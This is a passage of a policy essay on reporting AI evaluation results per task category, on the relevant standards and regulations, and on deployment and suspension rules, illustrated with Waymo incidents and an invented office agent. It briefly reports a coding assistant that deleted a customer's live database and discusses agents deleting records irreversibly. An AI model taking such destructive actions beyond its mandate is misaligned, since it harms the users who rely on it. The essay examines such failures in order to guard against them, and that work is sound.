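In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed *model cards*, short documents that describe a model's intended uses and its results for different groups and conditions. Ryan Burnell and colleagues went further in 2023 and, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary, called for results to be broken down by any feature of the problem that might affect performance, either instead of or alongside overall scores. They also noted that outsiders increasingly can't produce such breakdowns, because large evaluations are expensive and companies restrict access to their best models.

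Recent American guidance recommends something similar, but only as an option. In January 2026, NIST published AI 800-2, a draft set of voluntary practices for testing language models with automated benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until March 31. Smith (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* that the draft recommends confidence intervals or standard errors and warns against claims that go beyond what a benchmark covers.

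Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes the draft's most relevant passage, which suggests that evaluators "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results". An evaluator could therefore publish only the average and still follow the draft. The draft also describes measuring worst-case behavior as an emerging practice. The Princeton researchers asked NIST to recommend reporting the worst outcomes, the spread of failures by severity and the variation between runs of each task.

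Civil rights groups wanted firmer rules. In *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the National Fair Housing Alliance and 17 other organizations asked for results broken down by race, sex, disability and other legally protected characteristics in areas such as housing and employment. They also asked NIST to define discriminatory outputs as a type of worst-case behavior that evaluators must assess in areas covered by civil rights law. In the alliance's earlier tests of how language models recommend homes to buyers, manual checks found invented information and faulty prompts that the automatic scoring had missed.

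*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, represents work by government bodies from nine countries and the European Union. It tells evaluators to identify the parts of an ability and measure them separately. But it does not cover how to interpret results or how to test agents, which are the systems most likely to delete a record or send a payment.

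*Evaluation Cards* (2026) comes closer to the minimum report. It asks evaluators to explain how the overall result relates to the results for subgroups, including any differences between types of error and why they did or didn't weight the results. The office agent's developer would then have to explain why 20 irreversible actions count for only 2% of the average.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological abilities, sets a minimum requirement and a higher one for full credit. For example, when people grade the answers, a report must at least state whether the graders largely agreed, and for full credit it must give a suitable statistic for their agreement. A standard for reporting failures could similarly require at least a list of categories with no successes or no tests, and the complete table for full credit.

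The European Union's AI Act is binding, but many of its rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a summary last updated in October 2026, says the law applies in part and will take full effect in 2028. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that amendments in force since July 27, 2026 extended the deadlines for high-risk systems. The new deadlines are December 2, 2027 for standalone systems and August 2, 2028 for systems built into products, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. The delay was partly meant to give companies time to obtain the necessary technical standards.

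As adopted in 2024, Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system's instructions to state its accuracy and any known circumstances that may reduce that accuracy or create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Where appropriate, the instructions must also describe the system's performance for particular groups of people. A developer that knows its system always fails at a dangerous kind of task would probably have to disclose this. But the article doesn't require a table of results for each kind of task, and a developer that never tested one kind may have no known failure to disclose.

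The Act's rules for general-purpose models come with a code of practice. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that the code's safety chapter requires evidence that evaluation results are sound, apply outside the test and can be reproduced. Those are good requirements, but an evaluation could meet all three and still pool a small category's results into a large average.

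Published reports often group results by something other than the system's tasks. Waymo's table counts outcomes, sorted by crash type, and California's new reports on self-driving cars count events, so neither gives a success rate for any kind of situation.

### Objections to detailed reports

Many readers will never look at a table with 100 rows, so the report should list the categories with no successes or no tests beside the average. If there are too many to fit, it can put those with the highest expected harm first, using exposure and the worst plausible severity to estimate harm for untested categories. A developer could still push an embarrassing failure down the list by underrating its severity, but using severity ratings from someone outside the company would make this harder.

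Results from small categories are noisy. If a system fails all three trials in a category, its true success rate could still be as high as 63%, so calling the result a "total failure" would be unfair. Reports should give the result as "0 of 3" with its confidence interval, and include more trials where a failure could do serious harm. Leaving out small categories would hide the most important ones, because dangerous tasks are often rare.

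NIST tested a type of statistical model called a *generalized linear mixed model* on results from 22 language models and three benchmarks, and found that it often measures uncertainty more precisely than current methods. But like the hierarchical model described earlier, it can estimate a success rate well above zero for a task the system never completed, so a report should also give the raw counts.

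Results from two versions of a test can differ by more than the intervals suggest. In the joint evaluation by Baek and colleagues, the best model was both fully correct and fully safe in 58% of runs of the Singaporean scenarios with one institute's software and 35% with the other's, although the models and scenarios were the same. A report should therefore identify the software and settings as well as the model.

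Published test questions can end up in a model's training data, which raises its score without making it better at the work. To avoid this, a tester can keep the questions private and still publish the categories, counts and results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends keeping questions or answers private for this reason. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes an American program that uses test data the models have not seen, starting with models that process both images and text.

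Rabanser and colleagues suggest creating new versions of each task by changing details such as field names and the order of results. The new versions make memorized answers less useful and let the tester keep the same categories from year to year.

However, secrecy makes errors in a test harder to find. Outside researchers found the errors in τ-bench's airline tasks because they could inspect the tasks. With a private test, the tester could let independent auditors check the questions, then publish them once a new set is ready, but neither step gives the public as much opportunity to find mistakes as an open benchmark does.

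The hardest objection to answer is that a list of failures may help attackers. If a report names a shopping assistant that always reveals supplier prices when a shopper insists, dishonest shoppers will know to insist. The developer can fix the problem before publishing the details, as software companies often do with security flaws. Until then, it can give the full results to regulators and to customers who agree to keep them confidential.

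Baek and colleagues published their scenarios and results but did not name the models. This gives attackers less information, but a company using one of those models can't tell whether the results apply to it.

Publishing most of the failures in this report's examples would not help an attacker much. Knowing that an agent can't coordinate three apps, or that a robot can't make pizza, mainly helps people who might rely on those systems. Reporting is harder when someone can trigger a failure on purpose and the developer can't yet fix it. Publishing such a failure exposes users to attack, but users can't protect themselves if it is kept secret, and no form of reporting avoids both problems.

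## What deployment rules should follow from a category with no successes?

A system that always fails at some kind of task can still be worth deploying if the failures do little harm or the tasks never reach it. A household can live with a robot that can't make pizza, and the office agent from the earlier example would be useful if someone else deleted the records and sent the payments. One way to turn this into a rule is to deploy a system only if each category is either reliably excluded or meets this condition:

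exposure × highest plausible failure rate × severity < limit

The highest plausible failure rate is the top of the 95% confidence interval. For an untested category, that rate is 100%, so a developer gains nothing by skipping the tests.

### How the rule differs from a minimum average

Suppose a company sets the limit at 200 units of harm per category for every 1,000 tasks. The table compares the office agent with an invented rival that is worse at ordinary work but completed all 60 irreversible actions in its test. "Harm" is the left side of the condition above.

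| Category | Tasks | Harm per failure | Office agent's failures | Harm | Rival's failures | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 900 | 1 | 45 of 900 | 60 | 162 of 900 | 186 |
| Harder | 80 | 1 | 8 of 80 | 15 | 24 of 80 | 33 |
| Irreversible | 20 | 100 | 20 of 20 | 2,000 | 0 of 60 | 97 |

On this mix of tasks, the office agent averages 92.7% and the rival 81.4%. A company that required an average of 90% would accept the office agent and reject the rival, while a company that followed the rule would do the opposite. But choosing the rival means staff would have to redo about 186 tasks in every 1,000 instead of 73.

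The rule also requires more testing where a failure does more harm. If the rival had attempted only 20 irreversible actions and completed them all, its failure rate could still be as high as 14%, which would mean up to 280 units of harm. It would need 29 successes in a row to get under the limit.

A limit on each category is easy to evade, though. If the office agent's developer treated each of the 20 irreversible actions as its own category, each would contribute only 100 units and pass. So the company also needs a limit on the total. It may also want a stricter limit for the worst outcomes, because the formula gives the same result for one failure that does 100 units of harm as for 100 failures that do one unit each.

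### Excluding the category

The most reliable exclusions don't depend on the system's judgment. After its coding assistant deleted a customer's live database, Replit began separating development databases from live ones. An assistant that can't reach the live database can't delete it. But useful work often requires the same permissions that allow damage. For example, an agent that needs to edit records can overwrite them with blanks even if it isn't allowed to delete them.

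Self-driving companies exclude places, times and weather by narrowing the operational design domain. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) explains that the car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down but kept going. The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its 3,791 driverless cars off fast roads where and when flooding was more likely.

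This exclusion works even if a car would make the wrong decision at the water's edge. But it relies on predicting the flood, so a car could still meet floodwater after a water main bursts on a dry day. NHTSA treats the exclusion as an interim remedy and requires Waymo to describe a final one.

Regulators can write exclusions too. California bars heavy driverless trucks from roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, except on direct routes between places such as distribution centers, charging stations and maintenance depots. The California DMV had planned to make companies list every such route but dropped the requirement after they objected to the burden. The exception is practical, but without the list, outsiders have a harder time checking whether a truck is allowed on a residential street.

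### Recognizing the tasks in time

Often the only way to exclude a category is to recognize each task in it as it arrives. Suppose the company adds a detector that catches 95% of the office agent's irreversible actions and sends them to a person. The agent still handles one of the 20, and if the person makes no mistakes, total harm falls from 2,053 units to 153. Each other row in the table changes one assumption.

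| Assumption | Total harm |
|---|---|
| No detector | 2,053 |
| Detector catches 95%, and the person makes no mistakes | 153 |
| Detector also wrongly refers 5% of the other tasks | 150 |
| Person mishandles 5% of the irreversible actions | 248 |
| Person mishandles 20% of the irreversible actions | 533 |
| Detector catches only 80% | 453 |

Wrong referrals reduce the harm slightly, because the person completes a few tasks the agent would have failed. But they also raise the person's workload from 19 tasks to 68, 49 of which don't need a person. Someone who sees mostly false alarms may start approving requests without reading them, and a rise in that person's error rate from 5% to 20% would do far more harm than the extra referrals prevent.

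The detector's 95% is also an estimate. If it comes from catching 95 of 100 examples, the true share of missed actions could be as high as 11%, and those actions could do more than 220 units of harm, which is over the limit. If the detector caught 950 of 1,000 examples, the share could be as high as 6.5%, which would mean 130 units. A category counts as reliably excluded only if the harm stays within the limit even at the highest plausible miss rate.

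Asking the agent how confident it is would be a poor substitute for a detector. Princeton University reports that agents' ability to tell which tasks they will complete has worsened in some cases. A check just before the action would probably work better, because the command to delete 400 clients looks irreversible even if the original request to "tidy up the client list" did not.

### Handing the task to a person

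If a system always fails at a category of task, even a mediocre person would do better. Someone who mishandled half of the irreversible actions would still cut the total harm to about 1,100 units, roughly half of what the agent would cause alone.

That comparison changes if the system can stop safely and wait. In Austin, a remote worker's wrong answer sent a stopped Waymo past a school bus, which was worse than leaving the car where it was. It is safer to make waiting the default and to test the people who can override it as carefully as the software. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asks Waymo what criteria its remote staff use to let a car proceed past a stopped bus, and how the company changes the screens they work from.

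A hand-off also takes time. A car traveling at 65 miles per hour covers about 950 feet in ten seconds, so it must slow down first if a remote worker is to decide in time whether it should enter a closed lane. After its cars drove into freeway construction zones in the spring of 2026, Waymo changed the software to slow the car when it detects a possible construction zone and gave remote staff more ability to help (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). These changes address the right problem, but cars entered another construction zone that November.

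### Setting a floor for each category

A category floor requires a system to reach a minimum result in a category before release, however good its average is. United Nations Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane-keeping on highways, contains one for cars that cut in. As first adopted, it requires the automated car to avoid a collision with a slower car that cuts in if the time left before impact, in seconds, is more than

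closing speed / 12 + 0.35

with the closing speed in meters per second. The formula allows 0.35 seconds to react and then assumes braking at 6 meters per second squared. At a closing speed of 10 meters per second (about 22 miles per hour), the car must avoid the collision if it has more than about 1.2 seconds. The other car's sideways movement must also have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds.

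This standard is clear and any tester can apply it, but it covers only situations that regulators thought of and could describe in numbers. A developer can also tune its software to the test, so part of the test should use situations the developer hasn't seen.

Mileage requirements are much weaker than a minimum success rate for each category. California requires companies to complete 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before they apply to deploy ordinary cars, according to the California DMV. If a car meets a school bus with flashing lights once every 10,000 miles, each phase would include about five encounters. Even if the car handled all five correctly, its failure rate in these encounters could be as high as 45%.

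To check whether a system meets a floor after release, a regulator needs to know how often the system has faced the task. NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its vehicles had encountered a stopped school bus, but that figure is missing from the public record. Koopman wants federal safety standards to include tests of how automated vehicles behave at school buses, stop signs, red lights, crosswalks and rail crossings. He grants that passing a road test can't prove a vehicle is safe, but argues that requiring one would keep clearly incapable vehicles off the road.

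### Blocking updates that make a category worse

Waymo's school bus problem came from a software update. According to Waymo's filing with NHTSA, its monitoring recorded the first known case on September 22, 2025, and the fix began reaching cars about six weeks later, on November 5. Running the old and new versions through the same simulated school bus stops would probably have revealed the difference before the release, if the set had included stops where the car might classify itself as blocking the bus.

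A rule that blocks any update that does worse in even one category would block nearly all updates. If a developer compares two equally good versions in 50 categories, and each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 92%. If the developer repeats the flagged comparisons on fresh trials and blocks the update only when the same category does worse again, the chance of wrongly blocking it falls to about 12%.

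The check also can't detect worse failures in a category where the system already fails every task, because the success rate there can't fall any further. An update could change the office agent from refusing to delete records to deleting the wrong ones, and its score for irreversible actions would stay at zero. The check therefore needs to compare the harm done as well as the success rate.

An agent can change even when the company deploying it releases nothing, for example when another company changes the underlying model. Princeton University recommends retesting agents at regular intervals to detect any resulting decline in performance.

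### How other fields set limits

American and European guidance for large passenger aircraft limits how often a failure may occur based on its severity. The limit is about once in a billion flight hours for a failure that would destroy the aircraft, once in 10 million hours for a "hazardous" failure, which might kill a few people, and once in 100,000 hours for a "major" failure, which makes the crew's job significantly harder.

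Regulators got the one-in-a-billion figure by dividing up a total. They started from a historical rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours and attributed about a tenth of those accidents, or one per 10 million hours, to failures of the aircraft's systems. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible failures of this severity and allowed each a hundredth of that rate, or one per billion flight hours. A company could divide its limit on an AI system's total harm among the categories in the same way.

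Chemical plants and factories use *safety integrity levels*, defined in the international standard IEC 61508. For a device that acts only when something goes wrong, such as an emergency shut-off valve, level 1 allows a failure rate between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 of the times it is needed. Level 4, the strictest, allows between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000. The office detector misses 1 in 20, which would put it in the level 1 range, though a real rating would also depend on how its developers designed and checked it.

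Cars need a different kind of analysis because they can be dangerous even when nothing is broken. ISO 21448, an international standard for driving systems, covers hazards that arise when a system works as built but misjudges the situation. Engineers following it sort situations by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, then work to reduce both known and unknown hazards. The Waymo software that drove past school buses is an example of such a hazard, since no part had failed.

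Koopman led the drafting of UL 4600, an American standard for driverless vehicles. It requires a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough for its intended use. The developer must keep checking the argument after release. California now requires a safety case for a permit, though companies submit a comprehensive description of the case rather than the case itself.

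Aircraft engineers reach very low failure rates partly through redundancy, which works less well for learned systems. If two independent pumps each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only about once in 10 billion hours. But two copies of the same model will tend to make the same mistake about the same school bus. Using different models helps less than independence would, because their weaknesses overlap. In *LiveUIBench*, all 17 models failed the same 339 of the 500 tasks.

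Testing can't practically confirm a very low failure rate. By the rule of three, confirming a rate of one failure in a billion hours would take three billion hours of testing without a failure. Aviation standards require developers to trace each software requirement to the code that meets it and to test that code thoroughly, usually without assigning the software a failure probability. A learned driving system may have no line of code for stopping for school buses, so developers couldn't trace that requirement in the same way.

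For most AI systems, tests therefore could not confirm a limit of one in a billion. Severity classes, a divided total and a written safety case are still useful, as long as tests can confirm the numbers and the worst categories are excluded.

### Who can order a restriction?

American car companies certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA can order a recall if it finds a safety defect. A recall requires a remedy but not necessarily a pause in service. NHTSA can later revisit a recall, as it has with Waymo's school bus recall. It can also demand information. In December 2025 it asked how Waymo decides to ground its fleet or restrict where it drives, and threatened penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day if the company didn't answer fully.

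California has more direct powers. Since April 2026, the DMV has been able to limit how many vehicles a company runs, or where, how fast and in what weather they drive, when public safety requires it. Local emergency officials can also close an area to automated vehicles, and companies must then direct their fleets to leave within two minutes. The best-known enforcement action before these rules was much less targeted. Cruise lost both its deployment permit and its permit to test without a driver, according to the California State Assembly.

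The DMV imposed a targeted restriction on November 11, 2026, barring Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Three Waymos had entered a construction closure on Route 101 on November 5, and another had tried to get past a rolling police roadblock the next day. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, a DMV spokesperson said the construction incidents had recurred despite the restrictions and corrective actions that followed similar incidents in May.

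Waymo had already limited its freeway driving twice because of this problem. In April, six of its cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix, and the company limited freeway driving until it had made operational changes. On May 18, seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area, and it limited freeway driving again. It began returning to freeways on June 25, after a software update. The cars entered the Route 101 closure about 19 weeks later, which suggests that resuming should require at least as much evidence as stopping.

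Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo's record of 95% fewer serious crashes did not prevent the ban. Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and said the one on Route 101 caused no injuries or collisions, but it paused driverless freeway rides in every market. According to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, Waymo must show that its cars can safely handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions before it can return to California freeways. This requirement sets a minimum standard for specific categories of driving, but the DMV has not announced a number that Waymo has to reach.

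Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a standard that would cover failures that don't cause a crash. A self-driving vehicle must travel safely and have an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic offense. The Act's safety principles must aim for at least the standard of a careful and competent human driver, a higher standard than that of an average driver. Regulators will be able to restrict, suspend or withdraw a vehicle's authorization. The government plans to implement the full scheme in the second half of 2027.

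Regulation No. 157 also uses a careful and competent driver as its benchmark, but it covers only lane-keeping on highways. The UN's vehicle regulation forum scheduled a vote for June 2026 on a much broader regulation for automated driving, which would require a safety case and monitoring of vehicles in use.

### Should Waymo have stopped in Austin?

In November 2025, the Austin school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road around school pick-up and drop-off. Waymo refused. According to Axios, it believed that after the update its cars handled school buses better than human drivers. The district asked again in December, after a bus camera recorded another violation, but Waymo did not agree, according to WSMV's *Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say* (2025). In January, the district repeated the request and told Education Week that it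 was exploring legal action. The district had to ask because Texas has barred local governments from regulating automated vehicles since 2017.

A reasonable suspension rule would have three parts:

- Service stops in a category when a dangerous failure recurs after the company says it has fixed it.
- The suspension covers only the places and times where that category comes up.
- Service resumes when trials in that category show that the fix works.

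Waymo met the first condition in December, when one of its cars passed a school bus after the whole fleet had the update.

Koopman suggests a stricter trigger, a points system like the one for human drivers, in which repeated violations would force a suspension or an exclusion. But a fleet collects points much faster than a person does. Austin's roughly 100 Waymos drove about as far in a year as 430 private cars, so a fixed points limit would punish a company for its size. However, the same software drives all the cars, so a violation by one is evidence about the rest. Counting recurrences after a claimed fix avoids penalizing size and still treats the fleet as one driver.

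The district's request fails the second and third parts of the rule. It covered every Waymo in the city, including those nowhere near a bus route, and it would have lasted until Waymo could guarantee that its cars would obey the law, which no company can do. The district could have asked instead for a failure rate below 1%, which would take 299 correct stops in a row with safety drivers on board to demonstrate.

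Waymo's refusal is also hard to defend because it could have routed its cars around stopped buses, as Koopman suggested. The earlier estimate for a ten-week pause assumed that people would drive the 250,000 lost miles, but with detours Waymo would still drive them. Suppose the detours added 2% to the distance and prevented 12 of the 15 illegal passes. At Waymo's own crash rate, the extra 5,000 miles would cause about 0.00006 serious crashes. The detours would reduce serious injuries overall if more than about one in 200,000 illegal passes caused a serious injury.

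At that rate, the 39.3 million illegal passes in the national survey would cause about 180 serious injuries a year, which is plausible. A complete pause would have been justified only at a rate implying more than 100,000, which is implausible. Waymo's cars may be less likely than human drivers to hit a child while passing, since their sensors were still working, and bus-tracking data may not have been good enough for the cars to avoid most buses. Even so, the detours look like a sensible precaution at a small cost.

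### The cost of waiting

The most serious objection to the deployment rule is that people die while a developer works to improve its system's weak categories. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves made this case for RAND in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They compared allowing self-driving cars on the road when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. They ran the comparison under hundreds of assumptions about how quickly people would adopt the cars and how quickly the cars would improve. Allowing the cars earlier saved more lives in nearly all scenarios, and the difference could reach hundreds of thousands over several decades.

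The result arises partly because each mile that a slightly safer car drives instead of a human prevents some harm immediately. The cars also improve with experience on the road, so a late start delays those improvements.

Waymo's record makes the argument stronger than it was in 2017, because its cars are far more than 10% safer. The fleet drives two million miles a week. If it were kept off the road for a year and average human drivers covered that distance, there would be about 320 more injury crashes, including about 20 with serious injuries. The known school bus violations had injured no one.

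New weak categories may also keep appearing. In a little over a year, Waymo had to deal with school buses, floods, construction zones and police hand signals. If regulators had grounded the whole fleet until it could handle all four, it would have missed most of that year's driving, and a fifth problem might have appeared as soon as it returned. Human drivers don't have to pass such a test. The reader who commented on Koopman's article estimated that most people commit ten or more moving violations a day, and argued that this is the standard to improve on.

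This argument is convincing against a rule that holds a system back until it can do everything, but much weaker against the rule above, which lets a developer exclude a category and deploy everywhere else. RAND's model compares whole fleets at different levels of average safety, so it doesn't include a fleet that is deployed early but kept out of the situations it can't handle. Waymo's service on ordinary streets kept running under the freeway restriction, and driverless freeway rides had been available in only five of its 15 metropolitan areas.

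A system may not recognize the category it always fails on. Someone then has to exclude a larger category that it can recognize, which can lose much of the benefit of using the system. Waymo's cars couldn't reliably tell when they were entering a construction zone, so California excluded all freeways, although most stretches of freeway have no construction on any given day. The cars then have to take ordinary streets, which have more pedestrians and intersections, or leave the trip to a human driver.

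Exclusions also add up. If a company has 20 of them and each independently blocks 3% of trips, only about 54% of trips remain. And excluding a category helps only if the alternative handles it better. A self-driving car that is mediocre in heavy rain may still be safer than the tired or drunk person who would otherwise drive.

The deployment rule should have one exception, which lets the system do excluded tasks, even if it exceeds the limit, when people would otherwise do them and cause more harm. The exception should require evidence from the excluded category, because a better average doesn't show that the system does less harm there. It will rarely apply to a category that the system always fails, unless the system's failures are mild and the human ones are severe.
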